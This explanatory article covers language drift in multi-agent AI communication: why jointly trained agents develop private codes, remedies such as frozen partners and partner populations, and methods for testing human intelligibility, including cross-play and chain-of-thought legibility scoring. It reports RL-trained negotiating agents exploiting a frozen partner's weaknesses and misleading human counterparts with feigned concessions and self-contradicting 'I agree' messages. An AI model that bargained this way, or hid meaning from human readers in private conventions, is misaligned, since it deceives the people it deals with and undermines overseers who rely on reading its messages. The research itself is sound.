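# Keeping agents' messages understandable to people: frozen partners, partner populations and human partners in training

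## Why agents trained together stop being understood

In AI research on emergent communication, several programs, called agents, learn to exchange messages because the messages help them solve a task together. Some agents start with no language and build a code out of arbitrary symbols. Others start with English learned from human text, because their designers want people to be able to read the messages or later take the place of one of the agents. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) divides the field this way and reports that many researchers consider language drift the main difficulty for agents that use human language.

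In language drift, an agent's messages move away from human usage while the agent trains for reward. The drift can affect grammar, the meaning of words, or what a reader may infer from a message. It makes the messages less intelligible, meaning that people outside the training pair are less able to act on them. Intelligibility is usually measured by those people's success at the task.

### The game and the training

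The philosopher David Lewis proposed the simplest setting in 1969. As Skyrms (2008) describes it in *Signals*, nature picks a state at random, a sender observes the state and sends a signal, and a receiver who observes only the signal chooses an act. Both get the same payoff, which is positive if the act fits the state and zero otherwise. The signals have no meaning beforehand.

A reference game is Lewis's game played with visible objects. A speaker sees a target object among distractors and describes it, and a listener who sees the same objects has to pick out the target from the description. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a version in which the objects are two cartoon scenes and both agents receive the same reward, positive if the listener picks the right scene and negative if it picks the wrong one. Negotiation and translation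 tasks are more elaborate, but they also score only the outcome, not the wording of the messages.

Training usually has two stages. First, supervised learning adjusts the model's parameters until the messages in a set of human recordings become probable outputs, which produces an imitation model. Then, in reinforcement learning, the agents play the game, and messages that led to high reward become more frequent. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, called this sequence the standard pipeline for goal-oriented dialogue agents. Joint training means that both agents update on the shared reward. Self-play is a wider term for any training without people in which an agent plays with copies of itself or with agents that train alongside it.

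Stopping after the first stage, imitation, would avoid drift, but agents then need reinforcement learning to perform considerably better. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), negotiating agents trained on human dialogues were fluent but gave in too easily. Similarly, a model trained only to caption pictures has not been trained to rule out the other picture a listener might choose. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect of doing so with human players. On difficult pairs of scenes, listeners found the target 81% of the time from a true caption picked at random and 97% of the time when the person choosing the caption could see both scenes.

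### Many codes earn the same reward

In a game with ten objects and ten words, where the reward depends only on whether the listener picks the right object, a perfect code gives each object its own word. The first object can have any of the ten words, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on, so there are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 10! = 3,628,800 perfect codes. All of them, including ordinary English, earn the full reward. With N objects and N words, there are N! perfect codes.

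Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, work through the smallest case, which has two messages, "push red" and "push blue". Two codes earn the full reward, and in one of them "push red" makes the listener push the blue button. The general reason, which Skyrms points out, is that switching the messages in the same way for sender and receiver doesn't change the payoffs.

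Suppose a pair of agents lands on one of the 10! codes at random, and a person reads the words in their ordinary sense. Each word has a one in ten chance of matching its English meaning, so the person succeeds 10% of the time on average, the same as blind guessing. Agents from two separately trained pairs have the same difficulty understanding each other. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, call such codes "equivalent but mutually incompatible". Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, exposes this incompatibility.

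The count depends on the assumption that all messages take the same effort to send. If some take more effort, and some objects come up more often than others, the best codes are those that use the low-effort messages for the common objects. Bullard and colleagues used this to get separately trained agents to agree on one code. But the agents agree on the code that takes the least effort, and nothing makes that code English.

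Human data narrow the set of possible codes more usefully. If recordings settle the words for seven of the ten objects, only 3! = 6 codes fit both the recordings and the reward, although five of those six still give some objects the wrong words. In *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) likewise observe that in larger games many policies satisfy both the data and the reward, and that fewer do as the data grow. They also found that agents did better with people's language when the human data came before self-play rather than after.

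### Why a human starting point does not hold

Starting with agents that already speak English might seem enough to keep their messages understandable. Such a pair already uses one of the 3,628,800 best codes and has no obvious reason to switch.

Part of the answer is that the pair may start out closer to losing the English meanings than it seems. In the game with the two buttons, let *p* be the probability that the speaker uses the messages in their English sense and *q* the probability that the listener does. The expected reward is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), since the pair succeeds when both follow English and also when both reverse it. Raising *p* increases the reward only if *q* is above one half, and raising *q* increases it only if *p* is above one half. Jacob and colleagues prove that if *p* + *q* is less than 1 at the start, joint training ends with the meanings reversed. Suppose the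 listener is mostly right (*q* = 0.7) and the speaker is poor (*p* = 0.2). Training pushes the speaker towards English and the listener away from it, and because the speaker starts further from one half, the listener falls below one half before the speaker rises above it. The pair ends up with a perfect score and both meanings reversed. If the listener had stayed fixed at 0.7, the speaker would have moved all the way to English, and the reward would have stopped at 0.7.

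In the same model, though, two agents that both start out mostly right keep using English, so this mechanism cannot explain why agents that have learned to imitate people well still drift. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) jointly trained two translation agents that communicated in English. The quality score of that English fell by more than half while the final translation improved.

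The toy game leaves out two things. One is that the reward does not depend on many properties of real messages. In the translation experiment, for example, the speaker had no incentive to end its sentences and tended to repeat the same token until Lee and colleagues capped the length.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a theorem about language drift in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They define drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's text, which grows without limit as the model gives ever lower probability to what people would write. Imitation penalises this divergence, so drift has a finite limit, but a reward for correct answers puts no pressure on the reasoning, so drift has none. The theorem covers a single model, whose written reasoning takes the place of a message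 between two agents, and it shows only how much drift training permits. In their experiments, separate runs from the same model on the same data developed different linguistic habits, as one would expect if many codes earn the same reward.

The toy game's other, more important omission is that human descriptions are often ambiguous in practice. English earns the full reward in the game, but when descriptions are ambiguous, a pair of agents can earn more by no longer using them.

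In an invented example, a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. In 80% of rounds, the human description fits only the target. In the other 20% it fits both pictures, for instance because both show a boy with a hat. An ordinary reader gets all of the clear rounds and half of the ambiguous ones, 80% + 10% = 90%. Now the speaker gets two phrasings, "a boy with a hat" and "a boy wearing a hat", and by chance uses "with" for the darker picture and "wearing" for the lighter one 55% of the time. A listener that learns from outcomes can pick up this correlation and raise the pair's score to 91%. The speaker then gains by making the correlation stronger, which gives the listener more reason to follow it. Eventually the pair has a private rule that "with" means the darker picture, and it scores 100%. Every message is still good English and true of the target, but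 the ordinary reader still scores 90%.

If the listener is instead frozen, so that its parameters no longer change, and it guesses evenly whenever a description fits both pictures, the private rule gives no advantage, because either phrasing succeeds half the time. The speaker can improve its score only by mentioning a detail that the listener already understands as distinguishing the pictures, such as the colour of the hat. If such a detail exists in half of the ambiguous rounds, the scores are as follows.

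| What the speaker does in ambiguous rounds | Ordinary reader | Jointly trained listener | Frozen listener that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses either phrasing at random | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows the private rule | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Adds a distinguishing detail where there is one | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Joint training favours the private rule. Against the frozen listener the added detail is the better policy, and the reader benefits from it too.

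The remedy depends heavily on the frozen listener guessing evenly. A neural network that learned from human captions may well have biases that no person shares. If it picks the darker picture 70% of the time after "with" and the lighter one 70% of the time after "wearing", the private rule raises the success rate from 90% to 94%, and training will lead the speaker to it. The remedy needs a well-calibrated listener, one whose confidence matches how often it is right and which is therefore unsure where people would be unsure.

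In an experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, a speaker described one of two scenes as "Mike has a hat" when the sentence was true of both. Its training partner picked the correct scene, but people could only guess. They distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar, as when one of their speakers repeated the word "camping". Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, as when another used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is a difference between what the speaker's partner and a person take a message to convey, which can occur even when the message is fluent and true, as in the hat example.

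Conventions that people can't follow can also form without any training. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ten ambiguous figures to each other over fifty rounds. By the end, pairs of GPT-5 models picked the right figure 99% of the time and pairs of people 93%, but mixed pairs only about 70%. Instructing the model to write short descriptions built on analogies, as people do, made its messages about as long as human ones but left most of the gap in accuracy.

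### Changing the partner

Several remedies for drift change the reward, for instance by adding a bonus for probable English. Others keep the same reward and change the agent's training partners.

The simplest of these methods is to train with a frozen partner, usually a model trained to imitate people. Lewis and colleagues used one for their negotiators after finding that updating both agents led the pair away from human language. However, the agent can learn to exploit any quirks the partner has, as in the example of the leaning listener.

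A partner population replaces the single partner with a set of partners, frozen or learning. Suppose that after "with", one listener picks the darker picture 70% of the time and another picks the lighter one 70% of the time. A rule that exploits the first listener's bias succeeds 70% of the time with that listener but 30% with the second, an average of 50%. A population helps only to the extent that its partners' quirks differ. Partners with the same weakness will reinforce the same exploit, and a population that learns together without human data can settle on a private code. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, applies the same idea within a single listener. Researchers test an agent with a held-out partner, one it never met in training, to find out whether it has learned more than its partners' habits.

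The most direct approach is to train agents with people, so that the reward depends on whether a person understood. But human time is expensive, and Lowe and colleagues note that current methods need too much data to learn this way from scratch. Developers therefore often use a simulated user, a model that plays the human side of the conversation, though this model has its own quirks too.

Each of these methods has to be judged on whether people understand the resulting agent and on what the agent loses on the task. A method can improve understanding while lowering task performance. In the invented game, using a frozen listener that guesses lowers the pair's score from 100% to 95% and raises the reader's from 90% to 95%. The pair's five-point drop is a loss for two agents that work only with each other, but not for an agent meant for people, because the reader scored only 90% to begin with.

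## How to test whether people understand the messages

A developer should set up the test before training begins, in order to score the agent at its human starting point and set aside some partner models that it will never train with. After training, the agent plays the same game with its training partner, with the held-out models and with people, and the gaps between the scores help to locate a problem. An agent that does well with its training partner but badly with held-out models probably relies on a private code. If it does well with held-out models but badly with people, the models probably share a habit that people lack. For scale, the developer also needs the score that guessing would earn and the score that two people earn when they play together.

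Testing on new games, the usual check in machine learning, cannot replace testing with held-out partners. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained speakers to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes, so a listener who guesses is right 33% of the time. One speaker could choose among about 51,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). Its training listener picked the right picture 98% of the time, and 94% of the time on new games. Held-out listeners, which had learned from separate data, were right on only 36% of new games. Only 1% of the tokens the speaker produced came from the vocabulary of the original shape descriptions. A speaker restricted to that 15-token vocabulary scored 80% with the held-out listeners.

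### The Abstract Scenes game

Lazaridou and colleagues used pictures from Abstract Scenes for their test with people. The collection has 10,000 cartoon pictures with about six human captions each. They made 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs, based on how similar the two pictures are. The scores below are for the difficult pairs.

Each speaker played with its own jointly trained listener, with a frozen listener and with people, who gave 400 judgements on each speaker. The frozen listener was the same for every speaker and had learned beforehand from human captions. To help it tell the pictures apart, a simple rule picked the target's caption that shared the fewest words with the other picture's captions. None of the speakers had trained with the frozen listener, so it served as a held-out partner. The gap between joint listener and people was largest for a speaker that had learned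 without any human language, which scored 98% with its joint listener and 50%, the level of guessing, with people.

A score from 400 judgements is an estimate. If people succeed with probability *p* and the *n* judgements are independent, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 77%, this is √(0.77 × 0.23/400) = 0.021. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 4 points either way, so the true rate plausibly lies between 73% and 81%. When two speakers each have 400 judgements, the margin on the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, almost 6 points, so the test cannot separate a speaker at 77% from one at 80%. Halving the margin takes four times as many judgements, so a margin of 2 points on one speaker's score needs about 1,700.

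The same formula applies to the human speakers in the previous section. Their listeners scored 81% with a random caption and 97% with a chosen one, in 50 games each. The margin of error on the 81% is about 11 points. The 16-point difference between the scores is larger than its margin of about 12 points.

The formula gives too narrow a margin if the judgements aren't independent, for example because some people are better at the game than others. If 20 people give 20 judgements each, a correlation of just 0.05 between judgements by the same person multiplies the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which widens the 4-point margin to nearly 6 points.

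### When every message is a true human caption

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested a speaker that saw both pictures and could only choose among captions people had written for the target, so every message was fluent and true. They then varied how much of the system the reward could change. Each agent has an image network, which turns a picture into numbers that the rest of the agent uses. In the most restricted version, training adjusted the speaker's choice of caption but neither agent's image network.

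| What training could adjust | Joint listener | People | Joint listener's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 points |
| Also the listener's image network | 96% | 88% | +8 points |

People did better than the joint listener at first, and worse once both image networks could change. If each human score is based on 400 judgements, the fall from 92% to 88% is about as large as its margin of error, so it would be weak evidence by itself. The gap between people and the joint listener shifted by 12 points, which is well outside the margin. Most of that shift happened because the pair improved while people did not.

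The previous section's example of a message that was true of both pictures, "Mike has a hat", comes from this experiment. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had agreed on an extra meaning, such as that the hat was yellow or that the target's pixels were darker. A person wrote the sentence, so checking its grammar or truth could not have revealed that people had to guess.

### Which automatic measures predicted human success

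Human judgements are too slow and expensive to collect at every step of training, so developers look for automatic measures. Lazaridou and colleagues tried four that are computed from the text of the message. For each of nine speakers, they checked whether each measure differed significantly between messages that led people to the right picture and messages that led them to the wrong one.

| Measure | Speakers for which it predicted human success |
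|---|---|
| Probability of the message under a general language model | 3 of 9 |
| Probability under a captioning model that sees the target | 0 of 9 |
| Share of its words that occur in the target's human captions | 6 of 9 |
| Share of its three-word sequences that occur in those captions | 5 of 9 |

None of these four measures depends on the other picture, so a caption that fits both pictures can get top marks on all of them. The general language model is still an easy way to detect broken grammar. The speaker that repeated "camping" got an average log probability of −442, compared with about −9 for an ordinary captioning model.

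A text's probability under a language model can also be a poor measure of whether people understand it. Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026) point out in *Glitter*, a study of the readability of administrative documents, that some texts are highly predictable to language models but incomprehensible to human readers.

The frozen listener was a better test than the text measures. Like a person, it sees both pictures and has to choose one, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that its success significantly predicted human success. Across the 13 speakers that played with all three kinds of listener, its score differed from the human score by about 4 points on average, compared with about 11 for the joint listener. But it tended to underrate ordinary human English, scoring 72% with randomly chosen true captions, where people scored 81%. It also stops being an independent test once a speaker trains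 against it. One speaker that did so scored 80% with it and 68% with people.

Even a model that played no part in training can give the wrong answer about whether people understand the messages. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained speakers to describe an object in a photograph so that a listener could point to it. They rewarded one speaker for each word that moved a frozen listener's guess closer to the object, then tested that speaker with a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, and with people.

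| Speaker | Success with the held-out model | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.7% | 75.2% |
| After training | 52.1% | 73.9% |

With 800 descriptions in the human test, the fall of 1.3 points is within sampling error, but the human results showed no sign of the 6-point gain measured with the held-out model. One cause may be that more than half of this speaker's descriptions contained doubled spaces, sometimes in the middle of a word. These are hard to notice on the page, but they disturbed the computer voice that read the descriptions to participants. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens from these spaces gave the listener model more chances to find the object without adding any meaning.

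The levels in the two columns are not comparable because the tests counted success differently. The model had to draw a box that matched the object's box closely enough, whereas at least two of the three people judging a description had to click inside the object's box. Only the changes within a column are evidence about training. Comparing the levels directly, as in the Abstract Scenes game, requires giving models and people the same task and the same rule for success.

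### Reading a cross-play matrix

A full cross-play test pairs every speaker from several training runs with every listener, and the results form a matrix. The matrix below is an invented example for three runs of a game with three pictures.

| | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker 1 | 98% | 35% | 41% |
| Speaker 2 | 33% | 97% | 36% |
| Speaker 3 | 38% | 34% | 99% |

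The pairs that trained together, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, average 98%. The other six cells average 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so almost everything these agents learned depends on having trained together. In a matrix with a smaller gap, a row that is low throughout would suggest a weak speaker, and a low column a weak listener. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, compared two training methods this way, with five runs each, and found that one produced a nearly even matrix and the other a strong diagonal.

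But an even cross-play matrix shows only that the agents share a convention, which may not be a human one. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to compress documents for other models and to ignore human readers. The models wrote in a mixture of languages, emoji and logical symbols. Six models then answered questions about documents that each of the six had compressed. On one set of questions, they averaged 83% whether they read their own compressed text or another model's, so cross-play showed no gap. They averaged 95% with the original documents.

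Zhu and colleagues also gave compressed texts to university students, in a small test with ten passages and three questions on each. The students' accuracy fell, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed high. In this case the problem could be detected from language-model probability. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, was at least 14 times as high for the compressed text as for the original under all eight models they tried. Cross-play among models could not have revealed the problem, so the matrix for an agent that will talk to people also needs a column for people.

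### Scores and ratings of legibility

Recent work on legibility mostly studies the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, because people hope to detect misbehaviour by reading it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model grade this text from 0 (gibberish or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow). Five reasoning models averaged between 97% and 99.9% of the maximum grade on difficult problems they had solved. To check the grader, the researchers corrupted good text, for example by encoding it or replacing its words with nonsense, and the grades dropped to half the maximum or less. They did not check the grades against how well people understood the text. The grader reliably detects severe damage, but this test doesn't show whether it would detect a private meaning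 in fluent text.

The evidence conflicts for one of the five models, DeepSeek-R1. Emmons and colleagues gave its reasoning a legibility score of 99.2%. But *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models, reports that R1 often mixes in nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before it returns to a coherent answer. A researcher who later reran that study's code through a different hosting provider had difficulty reproducing the R1 result, as described in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, and another researcher reported similar difficulties in a reply. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how the model was hosted, so legibility scores should be reported with the provider and settings as well as the model's name.

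Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, study legibility between models of different strength, which provides little evidence about legibility to people. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people, 25 for each of four kinds of reasoning text, to rate five examples on a five-point scale. On whether they understood the reasoning, people gave R1's text 3.46 and summaries of the same text 4.55. Yet of the four kinds, training on R1's text worked best for three of the four smaller models they tried.

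Such ratings measure whether readers feel they understand a text. They can detect confusing prose, but a person would probably give "Mike has a hat" full marks and then choose the wrong picture half the time. To test whether people understand a message, researchers have to make them act on it. If the task has no picture to choose, researchers can ask comprehension questions, as Zhu and colleagues did in their student test.

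### Running the games with people

People learn an agent's habits quickly. If an agent always says "onion" for a cat, a listener who plays ten games in a row with it will soon understand, and the score will rise even though a new listener would not understand. Gupta and colleagues therefore did not tell participants which agent they were playing with, and never gave them the same agent twice in a row. Lazaridou and colleagues ran three sessions, each with a group of similar speakers, and mixed those speakers' messages within the session. If one person will work with the same agent for months, the developer may also want to know how fast people adapt to it, which requires a separate test with repeated games.

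An agent that will both talk and listen needs a test in each role. Gupta and colleagues collected 1,000 games per agent with a human listener and 400 per agent with a human speaker. They also had pairs of people play the game to find the highest score to expect. With 1,000 games, the margin of error on a score of 77% shrinks to about 2.6 percentage points.

Some participants will click at random, which lowers every agent's score and makes the agents look more alike. In the photograph game, Wright and Suhr gave each participant up to 40 descriptions and mixed in five that people had written. Participants who found all five objects without asking to see the text of the spoken description earned a bonus. Wright and Suhr excluded everyone who found fewer than four, which was more than 100 of their 751 recruits. Basing this filter on human-written messages, as they did, is safer than basing it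 on the agent's own, because excluding people who fail to understand the agent would automatically raise its score.

One study measured how long people took as well as how often they found the right object. After training, one of its speakers led people to the right object 85% of the time, 10 points more than before, but its descriptions averaged 24 words and listeners took 11.3 seconds. With descriptions written by people, which averaged 3.4 words, listeners succeeded 92.5% of the time and took 3.9 seconds.

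## Training a negotiator against a frozen imitation of people

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues used a frozen partner to train a program that bargains in English over books, hats and balls. Two players see the same five to seven items and chat about how to divide them. Each player knows only their own values for the items, and the whole collection is always worth 10 points to each player. Some items have value for both players, so they can't both score 10. When one player signals that they have a deal, each separately records who gets what. Both score zero if their records conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

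In a reference game the speaker and the listener share one reward, but in a negotiation one player can gain by making the other worse off. An agent can therefore raise its score against a weak training partner by pressing for deals that a person would refuse, even without using a private code.

### The training procedure

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The players reached a deal in 80.1% of the conversations. Each conversation provided two training examples, one from each player's side. A neural network, the imitation model, learned from these examples to predict both players' words and the final division.

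The researchers then made two copies of the network. Copy B stayed frozen and stood in for a person. Copy A bargained with B and learned from the results by a method called REINFORCE. After each conversation, every token xₜ that A had written received a credit:

R(xₜ) = γᵀ⁻ᵗ (r − μ)

Here r is A's score in the conversation, μ is the average score so far, T is the length of the conversation in tokens, and γ is 0.95, which gives later tokens more credit. (This is the form used by Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*; the original has a stray extra sum.) The update then moves A's parameters θ in the direction

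Σ R(xₜ) ∇θ log pθ(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, g)

where the sum runs over the tokens A wrote, and g stands for the items and their values to A. Tokens with positive credit become more probable in similar situations, and tokens with negative credit become less probable. If A has averaged 5 points and now scores 8, a token at the very end of the conversation gets a credit of 3, and a token ten places earlier gets 3 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1.8. If the conversation ends without a deal, A scores 0 and the credit at the end is −5.

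After every four of these updates, A made one supervised update on 16 examples from the human conversations. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was five times as high for the supervised updates. Training ran for 4,086 simulated conversations. If each conversation led to one update, A trained on about 16,000 human examples, or roughly one and a half passes through the data. Human conversations therefore remained a large part of the training after the imitation stage.

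When the bots' language drifted during joint training, the Facebook researchers froze one bot and kept training the other. Press stories in 2017 that Facebook had shut down the bots for inventing a language were therefore misleading.

### Results against the model and against people

Besides reinforcement learning, the researchers tried planning, which changes how the agent chooses a message but not its parameters. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten messages, simulates five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sends the message with the highest average score. The agent's own network plays both sides in these simulations, so planning also relies on a model of how people respond.

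The test used new scenarios. The human players believed they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to notice that they weren't. The scores below are average points out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Score against the frozen model | Score against people | People's own score | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
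| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues write that their agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the imitation model in negotiations with humans, but this holds only on some measures. In completed deals, the imitation model averaged 6.2 points, the reinforcement-trained agent 6.4, and the same agent with planning 8.0. The claim also holds for the agents' scores relative to their human partners', and only the agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning scored more than the people it faced. Averaged over all negotiations, however, both reinforcement-trained agents scored below the imitation model. Only the agent that planned without reinforcement learning scored above it.

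The average score is the share of negotiations that end in a deal times the points per deal. For the imitation model this gives 0.765 × 6.2 = 4.7, and for the reinforcement-trained agent 0.673 × 6.4 = 4.3. If the trained agent had made deals as often as the imitation model, it would have averaged 0.765 × 6.4 = 4.9, so its lower average came entirely from people walking away.

The published scores have no margins of error. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, repeated the training and had each agent bargain with about 100 people. The standard error of the reinforcement-trained agent's score was 0.39 points, so the difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about one point. The drop from 4.7 to 4.3 is well within that margin, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the agent worse with people. The agent gained 1.7 points against the frozen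 model but had no visible gain with people.

The deals became more efficient. A deal is Pareto optimal if neither player could get more without the other getting less. Of the deals the imitation model made with people, 66.2% were Pareto optimal, compared with 69.1% for the reinforcement-trained agent and 82.4% when that agent also planned.

### How far the language moved

Lewis and colleagues measured how well each model predicted messages that people had written in the test scenarios. After reinforcement learning, perplexity on these messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 5.47 equally likely words. The increase compounds with each word, so a human message of average length, 7.6 words, is about 40% less probable under the model after reinforcement learning.

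Each model also ranked 2,083 human messages by how likely it was to send them, and the researchers recorded the rank of the message the person had actually sent. The average rank was nearly the same for the imitation model (522) and the reinforcement-trained one (518), but 844 or worse with planning. The planning agent's choices of message were the second least human, after those of the agent that combined planning with reinforcement learning, yet it did best with people. This result fits Lewis and colleagues' point that such differences may come from strategy rather than from worse English.

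When the imitation model played against itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the human data, and the researchers found that the overwhelming majority of the new ones were fluent. But they also describe a recurring fault in coherence, caused by how the partner responded in training.

### How the agent exploited its partner

The goal-driven agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked better against the frozen model than against people, who often chose to score zero rather than give in to an uncompromising opponent. An invented example shows why training would favour the habit. Suppose an unfair deal is worth 9 points to the agent, and a fair offer, which is always accepted, is worth 6. The frozen partner accepts the unfair demand 30% of the time, however often the agent makes it, and never leaves. Over five attempts, the agent succeeds with probability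 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% and averages 7.5 points. If people also accept 30% of the time but half of them walk away after each refusal, the agent succeeds only 46% of the time and averages 4.1 points, less than the fair offer.

The frozen partner tends to agree whether or not the deal is good for it, because it imitates recorded conversations and, as Chawla and colleagues observe, about 80% of those end in a deal. In one of their examples, it accepted a division that gave it 0 points and the agent 8. When they let two reinforcement-trained agents bargain with each other, both kept asking for what they wanted and neither looked for a compromise.

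The other habit was to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent learned that these phrases make its offer more likely to go through, because in the human data messages that begin this way usually come near the end of a negotiation, and the other player rarely keeps bargaining. Such messages contradict themselves, and the human players found them frustrating. The words are ordinary English, but what they imply has drifted, because the agent no longer uses "I agree" only when it agrees.

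Not every doubtful tactic came from the simulator's weaknesses. In one conversation with a person, the agent valued only the two hats. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books as if this were a concession, and scored all 10 points while the person scored 6. The tactic misled the person because they understood the words in their normal sense, so a test of intelligibility would not reveal it.

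### What freezing contributes without human data

Lewis and colleagues combined the frozen partner with supervised updates on human conversations, so their results cannot show which of the two kept the English readable. Kwon and colleagues separated the two methods in the same bargaining game. Their agents chose among five moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) instead of writing free text, and a proposal also specified a division of the items. Grammar and word meanings could not drift, so the experiment isolates the effect on strategy.

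The agent trained against a frozen partner without supervised updates outscored its partners by the most, but it made the fewest deals and kept repeating the same unfair proposals. The agent trained with supervised updates mixed in made more deals but gained less from them. In tests against a model standing in for a skilled negotiator, the imitation model and its partner reached the highest possible joint score in 7% of negotiations, compared with 6% for the agent with mixed updates and 3% for the agent without supervised updates. A study with 101 people produced the same overall pattern.

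Kwon and colleagues also varied how often the supervised updates came, from one after every reinforcement update to a single one after 4,085. The results fell roughly between those of pure imitation and pure reinforcement learning. More frequent supervised updates therefore bring the agent closer to the human data, but also bring back the faults in those data. This effect was probably stronger than usual because the researchers had deliberately kept only conversations with little variety, which made the imitation model too quick to agree.

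They attribute the exploitation to freezing the partner. As the learning agent tries new moves, it reaches situations missing from the partner's training data, where the partner's replies are a poor guide. Because the partner is frozen, it cannot learn to refuse unfamiliar tactics. Their remedy was to have an expert show the partner how to answer such moves. In the experiments, the expert was another model.

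Lowe and colleagues tested freezing in a reference game with English captions to measure how well the trained listener understood people. The listener had to pick which of ten photographs a human caption described. All their freezing schedules began with supervised learning, then alternated blocks of self-play with blocks of supervised updates. In one, the speaker stayed frozen after the initial stage, so only the listener kept learning. In another, a coin flip decided each time whether the speaker would stay frozen.

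Freezing the speaker slightly improved the listener's accuracy on human captions, and training converged faster. The researchers call the differences between most schedules relatively small and doubt that the schedules would rank the same way in other settings. The exception was a schedule with no supervised updates after self-play began, which did much worse than the others. Under the alternating schedule, accuracy on human captions usually fell during a block of self-play, then rose after the next supervised block to a higher level than before. Every schedule with freezing also had supervised updates, so this experiment measures only what freezing adds to them. The listener trained with a permanently frozen speaker did not do well in self-play, which led the researchers to try the coin flip.

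### Visual dialogue with one frozen bot

Visual dialogue provides a similar comparison in a cooperative task. A question bot sees only the caption of a photograph, while an answer bot also sees the photograph. They exchange ten questions and answers, and after each round the question bot makes a numerical guess at the image. Both bots receive a reward based on how much closer each guess is to the right image than the last one.

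The game's designers started with imitation models, then either trained both bots together or kept one frozen while the other learned. The pair that learned together was best at identifying the photograph. To test how human the answer bot's replies were, they gave it questions from people's conversations, each with 100 possible answers, and recorded where it ranked the answer a person had given.

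| Training of the answer bot | Average rank of the human answer (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.83 |
| Reinforcement learning, both bots learn | 21.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, question bot frozen | 21.52 |
| Question bot frozen, with supervised learning of human answers | 21.13 |

Freezing the question bot barely changed this measure, but adding supervised learning to freezing made a larger difference. All four differences are small on a scale of 100, and the rank of a human answer does not show whether people would understand the bot's own answers.

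The designers reported that the two bots that learned together kept to English. They showed people 16 images and a conversation between the bots, and asked them to pick the five images the conversation was most likely about. The right image had an average rank of 2.73 with the jointly trained bots and 3.70 with the imitation models. But in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) used the same training method with modified networks and found that the bots still produced ungrammatical and incoherent messages. In one example, a bot answered the question "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" with "you couldn't be late teens, his".

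The training method was meant to prevent this. At first, nine of the ten rounds of each conversation used supervised learning, but all of them were gradually switched to reinforcement learning, so by the end nothing tied the bots to the human data. Agarwal and colleagues say that the language breaks down quickly if the bots learn from each other for too long, so the two teams may have stopped at different points. People can also pick out a picture from broken sentences if the sentences mention the right objects. The designers' test with people did not include the versions with a frozen bot, so it doesn't show whether freezing would have kept the conversations readable.

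### A partner that does not give in

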